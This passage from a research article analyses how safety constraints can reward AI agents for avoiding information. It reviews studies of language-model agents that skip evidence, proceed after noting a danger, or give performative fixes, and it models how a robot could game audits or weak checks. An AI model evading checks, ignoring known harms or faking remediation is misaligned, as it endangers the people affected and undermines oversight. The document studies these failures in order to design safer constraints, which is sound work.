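This is the clearest sign in these experiments that a constraint can make a language model look less, but it comes mainly from one model, the oldest of the four. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 looked every time despite the clause. When looking already meant losing 60 points, adding the duty with the clause raised inspection from 33% to 55% for GPT-5.5 and from 72% to 96% for Opus. In the main benchmark, the condition in which asking for the report could itself lead to cancellation also led three models to inspect almost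 every time and o3 to inspect more often. A model that only counted points would have inspected less. Tafveez suggests that mentioning an obligation may make inspection look like normal procedure rather than optional.

He also edited individual scenarios in which a model had skipped the evidence. Removing the duty led o3 to inspect the evidence in 64% of its 25 cases, Sonnet in 8% of 25, and GPT-5.5 in none of 23. Opus had no such cases. These edits confirm that o3 responds to the duty, but removing it presumably also removed any threat of cancellation attached to it, so they can't show whether the duty itself or the threat made the difference.

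An experimenter could isolate the effect of the knowledge trigger by adding a condition in which the same duty applies whether or not the model looks. For example, an inspector could open the records before launch and enforce any repairs, so that skipping the inspection would no longer protect the launch. If o3 went back to inspecting every time, that would show it had avoided looking because the duty depended on it. Grossman and van der Weele's other method would also work with models. The experimenter would offer a few points for leaving a free report closed, and compare how many accept with and without the duty.

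Gemini 3.6 Flash classified the models' explanations. For skips, it first checked whether the model had described ignorance as useful, and it never found such a case. Two people who classified a sample of 90 explanations agreed with it 92% to 94% of the time. But a model's stated reasons can leave out what influenced its choice, and training can distort them, as Howe and Carroll found. Tafveez himself says that the lack of explanations describing ignorance as useful doesn't prove that the models had no motive to avoid information.

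SAFE is a preprint by a single author, and its scenarios are simplified, single-turn choices. The instructions specify that the model can look, what it loses by looking and how likely an issue is, whereas an agent at work would often have to notice that something was missing. The points appeared only in the instructions and were not used to train the models, so the results show how existing models respond to a described incentive, not what they would learn from a real one.

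### Agents that read only what the task requires

Agents doing longer tasks also miss evidence when no rule gives them a reason to avoid it. In the SEAM benchmark, Zhou and colleagues gave agents ordinary office work, such as booking a spa session for a client, on a simulated computer. According to one page, the client is 22 weeks pregnant and should stay out of water above 38 °C. According to another, the session is in a hot tub at 40 °C. Neither page is alarming alone, so the agent has to combine the two facts to see that it shouldn't make the booking.

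In some scenarios, the fact about the person was in an extra email that the task never required the agent to open. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never opened this email and carried out the harmful action in 98.7% of runs. When it reasoned first, it opened the email in 6% of runs and carried out the harmful action in 92.7%. Eight of the nine runs in which it opened the email ended without harm. A later build of the model opened the email in 48% of runs. It did harm in 14% of those runs, compared with 88% of the runs in which it left the email closed.

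These agents failed to read the email, but they had nothing to gain by leaving it unread, since they didn't know what was in it and no rule punished them for reading it. They also had enough steps left to read it, as the typical run took 11 or 12 steps and the limit was 40. The large gap between runs in which the agent opened the email and runs in which it didn't may be partly because the agents that opened it were more careful, but the email clearly contained what the agent needed.

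When the task did lead through the page with the fact about the person, ten configurations of open-weight and other commercially available models opened it in at least 99.3% of runs. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still failed to act on what it saw and did harm in 39% to 87% of these runs, depending on where the fact appeared and whether the model reasoned first.

Zhou and colleagues then showed the same models the same pages and asked whether to proceed. Models that reasoned first answered "stop" on 90% to 97% of the harmful tasks. As agents, they carried out 18% to 51% of the harms, although they answered "stop" in 81% to 89% of those cases when asked. Two other models checked whether the agents had stated the danger in writing before doing harm. The later DeepSeek build had done so in 81% to 87% of its harmful runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in at least 63% to 69%, Qwen3.8-Max in 62% and GLM-5.3-Flash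 in 50%. In one run, the agent noted that an MRI scan is dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker, called this a potential safety issue and confirmed the scan.

An agent that writes down the danger and proceeds behaves more like someone who reveals the other player's payoffs and takes the 6 dollars anyway. It isn't using ignorance to get around a rule. A belief limit applied to these written statements would have stopped it, although an agent trained under such a limit could learn to leave them out.

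For comparison, Zhou and colleagues replaced some of the safety limits with spending limits of the same form, such as a maximum price for a tour, and the agents broke these even more often. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash broke the spending limit in 100% of runs without reasoning and 92.6% with it, compared with 82.3% and 52.6% for the safety limits. So the agents were not ignoring safety information in particular. But a spending limit blocks the booking just as a safety limit does, so the comparison doesn't show whether the agents were bad at using what they had read or inclined to overlook whatever stood in the way of the task. A fact that made no difference to the booking would be a better control.

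The position of the warning also mattered. Zhou and colleagues added one sentence that spelled out the danger, either to the user's instructions or to the email that the agent read on screen. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and its later build did harm in 0.9% to 17% of runs when the sentence was in the instructions, and in 7.4% to 58.3% when it was in the email. Telling an agent in general terms to check the screen for anything unsafe helped less than telling it what the danger was. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the general reminder reduced the rate of harmful actions from 77.6% to 55.5% without reasoning and from 50% to 28.3% with it.

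The Claude and GPT models in the study did harm in no more than 3.6% of runs on the required pages. Three of the five configurations kept harm this low partly by not finishing their work, and completed only 24.2% to 65.5% of safe but otherwise identical tasks.

### Acting when the record is missing

Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, studied agents that use software tools for tasks such as refunding a duplicate charge. Before issuing the refund, the agent has to look up whether the charge is a duplicate, whether it qualifies for a refund and how much it was. The researchers tested five models, each with two programs for running it as an agent.

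In tasks that called for a single action, when agents acted, they did so before they had all the required evidence 37% to 67% of the time. Once they had the evidence, nine of the ten combinations took the correct action at least 93% of the time. Like the models in SAFE, these agents went wrong mostly because they hadn't looked, not because they misused what they found.

Other tasks required the agent to investigate and then take no action. The agents stopped before completing the investigation in 22% to 63% of these cases. An agent that skipped evidence to keep a profitable action available would have no reason to stop early here, since it also gave up the action. These agents seem to have a general tendency to investigate incompletely, whether or not it leads them to act.

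Lin and colleagues also tested what agents do when a decisive record is unavailable. They withheld one such record in each of 43 tasks and ran three of the model and program combinations. The agents acted less often than when the record was available, by 37 to 45 percentage points, but they still acted in 66 of 129 runs. In 65 of those 66, the agent had at some point in the run called the tool that should have supplied the record, although Lin and colleagues can't establish that it noticed the record was missing before it acted.

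In 22 of the tasks, the experimenters instead changed the record so that it ruled out the action. This reduced action by 54.5 to 70 points, a larger drop than the missing record caused. The agents therefore responded more to an unfavorable record than to a missing one, as does a budget on recorded harm that counts a missing record as zero harm. An agent that responds this way could benefit from a gap in its evidence, but in these tests the experimenters created the gap and the agents could not choose it.

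Trying to make the gap more obvious with an explicit warning that missing evidence doesn't imply safety had no clear effect. Presenting the relevant tool responses together reduced the number of runs with an action from 23 to 18, 20 to 14 and 23 to 13 out of 43, though the reduction was statistically clear only for the last combination. The largest reduction, to 6, 10 and 6 runs, came when the requester claimed that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory. Lin and colleagues interpret this as a response to the conflict between that claim and what the tools returned.

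### Paying to look on someone else's behalf

In the dictator game, the person who looks does so for someone else's benefit. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, built a game for language models with a similar conflict, but one in which an agent must give something up to look. Each of two agents must choose among several options, one of which is unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one, by paying for a query, and can then post a warning. An agent that makes a query also gives up the chance to earn a reward of 0.35 by answering a simple question of its own.

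In one experiment, Malenfant scripted the partner's behaviour so that a query always led to success for the pair, worth 1 in total, and not querying always led to failure. The agent received a share $\alpha$ of that success. If the query cost $k$, its own gain from looking was

$$\alpha-0.35-k .$$

For example, with a query cost of 0.10, the agent gained from looking only if its share was above 0.45, although the pair gained at any share.

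Three of the five models tested switched from not looking to looking at almost exactly the predicted share. GPT-5.6 Sol never queried just below this break-even point, queried 68.9% of the time at it, and always queried just above it. Its average error over nine query costs was 0.013, compared with 0.024 for Nemotron-3 Ultra, an open-weight model, and 0.030 for Claude Opus 4.8. When these models declined to look near the break-even point, they were saving their own reward, and nothing they could have learned would have restricted what they were allowed to do.

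Models that understood the payoffs didn't always choose the option that maximized their own reward. Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 identified the more profitable choice in every comprehension check, but when a query would have reduced their own reward, Opus still made it in 46.3% of decisions and Fable in 97.9%. Their explanations sometimes acknowledged the loss and gave priority to protecting the other agent. Fable queried less often in the full game, where its partner was another model instead of a script. There it queried in only 26.7% of cases at a cost of 0.10, and never at a cost of 0.40.

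Malenfant also used an automatic method called GEPA to rewrite the models' instructions to increase their score, which put the decision to look under optimisation pressure. For Muse Spark 1.1, the pair's success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, while its use of queries fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. Malenfant had designed the game so that the most attractive option was always unsafe. The new instructions were to avoid that option and take the next best, so the model no longer needed to look.

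The optimised model's success rate dropped to 12.5% when Malenfant made the position of the unsafe option unrelated to its attractiveness, and to zero when he reversed the relationship. With its original instructions, the model succeeded in 89.1% and 100% of these games respectively, because it still made queries in more than 85% of cases. Optimisation had removed this habit because queries reduced the model's reward and a shortcut gave the same answer. No safety constraint was involved. An operator who checked only the score from before Malenfant changed the games would have seen a perfect result.

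## Constraint designs that remove the gain from ignorance

An agent stops gaining from ignorance when skipping a check neither improves its record nor keeps a higher-reward action available. Designers can achieve this by changing which harm they penalize, what the agent may do without checking, or how they reward checking. This section compares these changes using the warehouse robot. As before, the aisle gives a reward of 10 and the detour 4, and someone is in the aisle on one trip in five. Using the camera doesn't reduce the reward, and the camera is always accurate unless an example gives it an error rate. Under a belief limit with a tolerance of 0.25, looking lowers the robot's average reward by 1.2 per trip. Under a budget of 0.05 on recorded harm, looking lowers it by 0.9, because the company hears of only one collision in ten when the camera is off.

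### Charging for harm that random audits find

The company can't charge for collisions it doesn't know about, but it can estimate them by having an inspector examine a random share $q$ of trips, chosen without regard to whether the camera was on. If the inspector finds a collision with cost $c$, the company charges $c/q$. It charges nothing for trips that nobody examined. The expected charge for the collision is then

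$$q\times\frac{c}{q}+(1-q)\times 0=c .$$

With a 10% audit and a tenfold charge, a robot that drives blind on every trip has an expected charge of 0.2 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.2, which equals the expected harm. A robot that looks but ignores the picture has the same expected charge, so the copying proof applies again. Under a budget of 0.05, a blind robot can now take the aisle on only a quarter of its trips. It earns 5.5, while a robot that looks earns 9.1, so the value of looking rises from −0.9 to +3.6.

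The company has to leave the robot's own pictures out of this calculation. If it also penalized every collision in the pictures, turning the camera on would double the expected penalty for the same driving, and the robot would again do better with the camera off.

Charges based on audits are much noisier than charges based on complete records. A blind trip incurs a charge of 10 with probability 0.02 and otherwise nothing, which gives a standard deviation of 1.4, compared with 0.4 for complete records. To estimate average harm with a standard error of 0.02, the company needs 4,900 trips instead of 400. With a 1% audit and a hundredfold charge, it needs about 50,000. Even with the charge of 10, 100 blind trips have a 13% chance of producing no charge, although the robot hits about 20 people. A training method that adjusts its penalty after each batch would then lower the penalty. If the software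 capped every charge at 5 to keep training stable, the charge of 10 would be cut to 5 and half of the harm would go uncharged.

The robot must not know in advance which trips the inspector will examine. If it did, it could avoid people on those trips and drive blind on the other nine in ten, hitting someone on 18% of all trips without incurring any charges. The company can prevent this by choosing the sample after the trips, provided that the evidence of a collision lasts until then. The inspector must also be able to audit every location. If the inspector can't enter a cold store, collisions there are never charged, however large the multiplier, and the robot gains by using that route.

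### Forbidding what the agent hasn't checked

A designer can also make missing evidence count against an action. Suppose the robot may enter the aisle only if it has used an available check and its belief afterwards is within the tolerance. Without a check, it has to take the detour and earns 4. With a perfect check it earns 8.8, a gain of 4.8. Because the detour is the only action allowed without a check, this rule meets Sulganik and Zilcha's condition for any comparison with not checking.

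To enforce the rule, the company needs a record of what the robot did before it entered the aisle. Everitt and colleagues consider reward functions that depend on an agent's whole history of actions and observations. That history identifies which deterministic policy the agent has followed, so the function could give reward only for a policy that does the task properly. They doubt this is practical, because programming the policy directly would usually be easier. A rule about checks requires only a small part of the history, such as whether the camera was on.

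Existing agents don't reliably follow such a rule on their own, and those that Lin and colleagues tested often acted without a decisive record. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) attributes this kind of behaviour to "compliance bias", an incentive to proceed that comes from training on human feedback, benchmark scores and product metrics. In its preliminary evaluation, agents from seven model families were substantially safer with a framework that made them pause when the grounds for acting were missing. The added friction varied between families, and designers could adjust it.

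A strict version of the rule stops useful work whenever a check fails. If the camera breaks down on 5% of trips and the robot must then take the detour, its average reward is 8.56. If the rule lets the robot fall back on the ordinary belief limit, its average reward rises to 8.86 and average harm rises to 0.01 per trip. But the robot then earns 10 when the camera is broken and 8.8 when it works, so it gains by letting the camera break. This fallback is safe only for failures that the robot can't cause or prolong.

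*When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) finds that making agents more cautious can make it easier for other people to stop them with invented warnings, even when the agents perform just as well on ordinary tasks. Checking warnings against independent records helped agents complete legitimate tasks, but only when the records were available and intact.

#### Empty checks

If any picture satisfies the rule, the robot will choose a useless one. The camera that is right 55% of the time never raises the robot's belief above 0.23, so the robot can take a picture, drive through on every trip and earn 10. It still causes 0.2 units of harm, the same as before the rule.

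The designer therefore has to specify how good the check must be. If the rule accepts any sensor that detects at least a share $d$ of workers, the robot's most profitable choice is a sensor that detects exactly that share and never raises a false alarm. The robot then earns $10-1.2d$ and causes $0.2(1-d)$ units of harm. With $d=0.9$, it earns 0.12 more than with a perfect camera, a tenth of what it used to gain by not looking.

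#### A company that could not rule out a danger

OpenAI applied a similar rule to its own work in August 2026. Its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets a "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. A model reaches this threshold if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company could not rule out this level for a forthcoming model, Astra. Because of this uncertainty, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access.

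In further tests, Astra achieved a perfect score on a benchmark for developing attacks from known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold. Two days later the company released Astra with stronger protections, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes.

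If doubt triggers the same restrictions as a positive finding, further testing can lift them but can't add to them, so a developer has no reason to delay it. But OpenAI's doubt came from evaluations it had run over the previous few days. A rule that takes effect only after an alarming first result still gives a developer a reason not to run the first test.

OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work.

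### Judging the agent by what it should have known

A designer can apply the limit to the belief that a reasonable check would have produced, instead of forbidding unchecked actions. Suppose a ceiling camera always photographs the aisle, and the robot can ask for the picture. The robot breaks the rule if it enters when that picture would have put its belief above 0.25, whether or not it asked. A robot that never asks can be sure of obeying only by always taking the detour, which earns it 4, while a robot that asks earns 8.8.

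The rule doesn't reward ignorance, because the robot can't change the ceiling camera's picture by declining to ask. The copying proof applies if we count that picture as part of the state of the world.

A rule against harm that the agent "knew or should have known" about removes the gain from ignorance only up to the required standard, and it still penalises knowledge beyond that. Suppose the ceiling camera is right 80% of the time and the robot also has a perfect camera of its own. If only the ceiling camera counts, the robot is allowed to drive at a worker it can see whenever the ceiling camera has missed that person, which happens on 4% of trips. The company could forbid this by applying the limit to the robot's own belief as well. The robot then earns 8.08 if it relies on the ceiling camera alone, but 7.84 if it also uses its own, because it has to avoid people the ceiling camera missed.

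The company also needs to find out what a skipped check would have shown. It can look up a stored picture or repeat a database query, but it can't always reconstruct what a colleague would have answered. Everitt and colleagues study a similar calculation for stopping agents from influencing how their reward functions are trained. The agent is rewarded according to the reward function that would have resulted if a fixed, safe policy had chosen the actions. To estimate that function, the agent needs to learn how people update it, and the update process must work the same way in the real and hypothetical cases. The calculation can also take a lot of computing power.

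#### Wilful blindness in law

Courts have several standards for people who cause harm without having checked for it. Some, unlike strict liability, depend on the person's state of mind. The US Supreme Court distinguished several of these in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011).

According to the opinion published by FindLaw, a Hong Kong company called Pentalpha copied a deep fryer made by its competitor SEB, using one sold abroad that had no US patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to study whether it could sell its version, but didn't tell him that it had copied the design. The lawyer failed to find SEB's patent and reported that Pentalpha's fryer didn't infringe any of the patents he had found.

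The lower court had held Pentalpha liable because it deliberately disregarded a known risk that SEB had a patent. The Supreme Court set a stricter test, under which a person is wilfully blind only if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The Court found enough evidence that Pentalpha met both conditions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011), this was the first time the Supreme Court had accepted wilful blindness as a substitute for actual knowledge.

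The doctrine comes from criminal law. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), the defendant had driven into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment of his car. He testified that he didn't know it was there, but there was evidence that he knew about the compartment and had reason to suspect what it held. The trial judge told the jury it could convict him if his only reason for not knowing was a "conscious purpose" to avoid the truth. A majority of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the defendant's objection to this instruction.

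The table applies these standards to a robot that drives blind with a belief of 0.2 and hits someone, as if the robot could be liable like a person.

| Standard | What makes someone liable | Is the blind robot liable? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Causing the harm | Yes |
| Negligence | Being unaware of a substantial, unjustified risk that they should have known about | It would be if it had overlooked the risk, but it knows the risk is 0.2 |
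| Recklessness | Knowing about such a risk and acting anyway | Yes, if 0.2 is a substantial risk |
| Wilful blindness | Believing the harm highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirmation | No, because 0.2 is not a high probability |
| Actual knowledge | Knowing that the harm will occur | No |

The doctrine of wilful blindness treats a robot that deliberately avoids learning about a highly probable harm as if it knew. This adds nothing to a belief limit of 0.25, which already forbids driving blind when harm is highly probable. The doctrine matters when the law punishes only knowledge, which is like setting the limit close to 1. Suppose the limit is 0.95 and "high probability" means more than a half. Without the doctrine, the robot gains $6p$ by not looking whenever the probability of a worker, $p$, is at most 0.95, so it can gain as much as 5.7. With the doctrine, it gains nothing by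 not looking when $p$ is above a half, but it can still gain up to 3 when $p$ is a half or less.

It is also hard to tell whether a trained agent deliberately avoided a check. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025), which concerns companies, proposes looking at the checks they could have made. Under this proposal, there is evidence of wilful blindness if a company chose not to run a cheap procedure that would have nearly settled the question, or arranged its systems to avoid running it. One example is a financial firm that skips such a check after its regulator has warned it that certain transactions strongly suggest an attempt to evade sanctions. An engineer could look for similar evidence in an agent's logs.

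#### Which kinds of ignorance excuse

*Ignorance as an excuse, formally* (Kubyshkina, Pereira and Petrolo, 2025) builds on the philosopher Peels's view that only some kinds of ignorance fully excuse a person from moral blame. A father who gives his daughter chocolate that a stranger has poisoned isn't to blame if he has no reason to suspect it. But if he has heard on the news that someone nearby is poisoning chocolate bars, and he notices that this one is open, he is partly to blame even though he doesn't know it is poisoned.

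In the first case, he either believes the chocolate is safe (Peels calls this disbelieving ignorance) or has never considered the question (deep ignorance). Both can excuse him fully. In the second case, he has considered the danger and suspended judgment, so his ignorance excuses him only in part.

Kubyshkina and colleagues express this in a logic of possible worlds, where a statement can be true, false or neither. Someone is excusably ignorant of a true statement if it isn't true in any of the other worlds they consider possible. The warehouse robot assigns a probability of 0.2 to a worker being in the aisle, so it considers a world where the worker is there and has no full excuse. A robot that is wrongly certain the aisle is empty would have a full excuse, and so would a robot whose model of the warehouse contains no people.

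This distinction is about blame, and using it as a safety rule would create a new incentive. A robot could no longer avoid the constraint by leaving its camera off, but it could still do so by becoming certain that the aisle was empty or by never considering that people might be there. US criminal law has a similar gap. Under the Ninth Circuit's jury instruction *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, a jury can't find that a defendant knew about drugs if the defendant actually believed there were none, or was simply careless or foolish.

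A designer can partly close the gap by warning the agent about possible harm. Kubyshkina and colleagues show how an announcement, such as the news about the poisoner, can make ignorance inexcusable. If the robot's instructions state that someone may be in the aisle, the robot can't be excused for never having considered that possibility.

### Replacing the limit with a charge

The concavity test showed that a linear or concave charge on belief never rewards ignorance. But if the company replaces the belief limit with a charge of $20b$, a high enough reward can outweigh the charge. If an urgent parcel raises the reward for the aisle to 30, a robot that sees a worker gains 26 by driving through instead of taking the detour, and the charge is only 20, so it drives through. A belief limit would stop it however urgent the parcel was.

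A steeper charge can work like a limit as long as rewards stay within known bounds. If the charge is $mb$, where $b$ is the robot's estimated probability of hitting someone, and the risky action earns $G$ more than the safe one, the robot takes the risk when $b$ is below $G/m$. With $m=1000$ and the usual $G=6$, it enters the aisle only when $b$ is below 0.006. If a camera that is right 999 times in 1,000 shows an empty aisle, $b$ falls to about 0.00025, so the robot can still use the aisle, which a tolerance of zero would forbid. But if a parcel earns 600 more by the aisle than by the detour, the robot accepts any risk below 60% of hitting someone.

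A concave charge penalizes small doubts heavily. When the probability that a worker is in the aisle is 1%, a perfect check is worth 0.14 units of reward under $20b$ and 1.94 under $20\sqrt b$. A robot with the second charge would give up almost 2 units of reward per trip to prevent one collision in a hundred trips, and could spend much of its time checking aisles that are almost certainly empty.

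The company also has to read the robot's beliefs correctly. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent could earn reward by entering belief states that the reward function misinterprets. Some agents could also have a reason to keep further training from changing the model that produces their beliefs. Everitt and colleagues leave it to future experiments to test whether designers can encourage transparent beliefs. If the charge is linear, the company can avoid the problem by charging for actual harm, estimated by audits, because actual harm equals expected harm on average when the robot's beliefs are accurate. The company can't make this substitution if the charge is strictly concave.

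### Requiring or paying for a look

A designer can keep the belief limit and also require the agent to gain a minimum amount of information before it acts, as Zhitnikov and Indelman do for exploring robots. Their rule requires the gain to be large enough with a set probability, which could rule out a useful camera for the warehouse robot. On 32% of trips, a camera that is right 80% of the time shows a worker, and the robot becomes less certain because its belief rises from 0.2 to 0.5. A rule that required uncertainty to fall on 90% of trips would reject the camera because of these pictures, which are the ones that protect people.

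A minimum average information gain has a different weakness, because a sensor that misses most workers can meet any minimum that this camera meets. The camera reduces uncertainty by an average of 0.182 bits, while a sensor that detects only 36% of workers but never raises a false alarm reduces it by 0.185 bits.

| Sensor | Average information gained | Average reward under the belief limit | Average harm |
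|---|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time | 0.182 bits | 8.08 | 0.04 |
| Detects 36% of workers, no false alarms | 0.185 bits | 9.57 | 0.128 |

Both sensors would satisfy a minimum of 0.18 bits of information, and the robot would choose the one that lets it hit three times as many people. If the rule counted information about anything in the warehouse, the robot could also satisfy it by reading shelf labels. The rule has to specify what the agent must find out and how often it may miss a danger.

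#### How large a payment has to be

The company could instead reward the robot for looking. Under the belief limit, the reward has to be at least 1.2 per trip for a perfect check, and at exactly 1.2 the robot is indifferent between looking and not looking. For the camera that is right 80% of the time, the reward has to be at least 1.92.

Under the budget on recorded harm, the payment has to be at least 0.9 if the robot must use the same camera setting on every trip. If it can choose before each trip, the payment has to be at least 1.08 for it to look every time. A blind trip gains 1.2 but uses 0.02 units of the budget, which the robot could otherwise have used to drive past workers it had seen, for a gain of 0.12.

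A bonus for using the camera doesn't make the robot act on what it sees. Under a budget of 0.25 on true-state cost, even a tiny bonus makes it switch on the camera, but it still drives through on every trip and causes 0.2 units of harm. Under the belief limit, it would collect the bonus for a useless check. With a bonus of 1.2 for any picture, a camera that is right 55% of the time brings the robot 11.2, compared with 10 for a perfect one.

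The company could give the robot a bonus only when it finds someone and takes the detour. A bonus of 6 on those trips still averages 1.2 over all trips, and it exactly replaces the reward the robot loses by detouring. A bonus of 7 would be too large, because the robot would then earn 11 when someone was in its way and 10 when nobody was, so it would gain by choosing busy aisles. The company would also have to confirm each sighting, or false alarms would earn the bonus.

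#### Leniency for harm that the agent finds

Leniency reduces the penalty an agent receives when it finds a problem. If the company counted collisions in the robot's own pictures only a tenth as much, recorded harm from the same driving would be 0.02 with the camera on or off, and the robot would no longer gain by turning it off. But the budget of 0.05 would let it drive past every worker it saw. Leniency can protect people only if it depends on what the robot does about the problems it finds.

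The company can also reduce how much reward the robot loses by making the required response. Suppose the robot may wait for the aisle to clear when it sees a worker, instead of taking the detour, and still earns 8 for the late delivery. It then loses only 2 on one trip in five, so looking reduces its average reward by 0.4 instead of 1.2.

Tafveez's experiments give some support to this approach. o3 inspected the evidence much more often when the duty to fix problems no longer came with a threat of delay or cancellation. Removing the charge for inspecting the evidence mattered even more. In scenarios where models had skipped the evidence, they inspected it in 91% to 100% of cases once the charge was gone. Tafveez selected these scenarios because the change could make a difference in them, so the figures don't measure the effect across all scenarios.

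Rewarding an agent for responding to a concern can also produce token responses. When the models in his benchmark chose to launch with a partial fix, another model classified their explanations. It labelled a fix "performative" if the fix acknowledged the concern without concretely resolving it. It gave this label in 94% of cases for o3, 91% for GPT-5.5, 64% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These labels were less reliable than those for the decision to look. A designer who offers leniency still has to check that the agent has dealt with the problem.

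### How the designs compare

The three-way conflict still applies to designs that keep a belief limit and allow some risk. For example, forbidding unchecked actions removes the gain from skipping a check but leaves a gain from choosing a weak check. The table shows the results for the robot with an initial belief of 0.2.

| Design | No gain from ignorance | Positive reason to look | Limit holds at every belief |
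|---|---|---|---|
| Belief limit alone | No, looking loses 1.2 | No, unless the initial belief is above the tolerance | Yes |
| Starting budget on audited harm | Yes, if the robot can't predict or influence the audits | Yes with a budget of 0.05, no with 0.25 | No |
| Belief limit, with unchecked actions forbidden | Yes for skipping the check, no for choosing a weak one | Yes, worth 4.8 | Yes |
| Limit on what the robot should have known | Yes, if its own extra knowledge doesn't count against it | Yes, worth 4.8 | No, only at the belief the standard check would produce |
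| Linear or concave charge | Yes, if the company can read accurate beliefs | Yes, if a linear charge is steeper than $6b$ | No |
| Belief limit with required information | Only if the rule specifies a good enough check | Yes, the robot can't act without it | Yes |
| Belief limit with payment for looking | Only if the payment covers the loss and the check is a good one | Yes, if the payment is above 1.2 | Yes |
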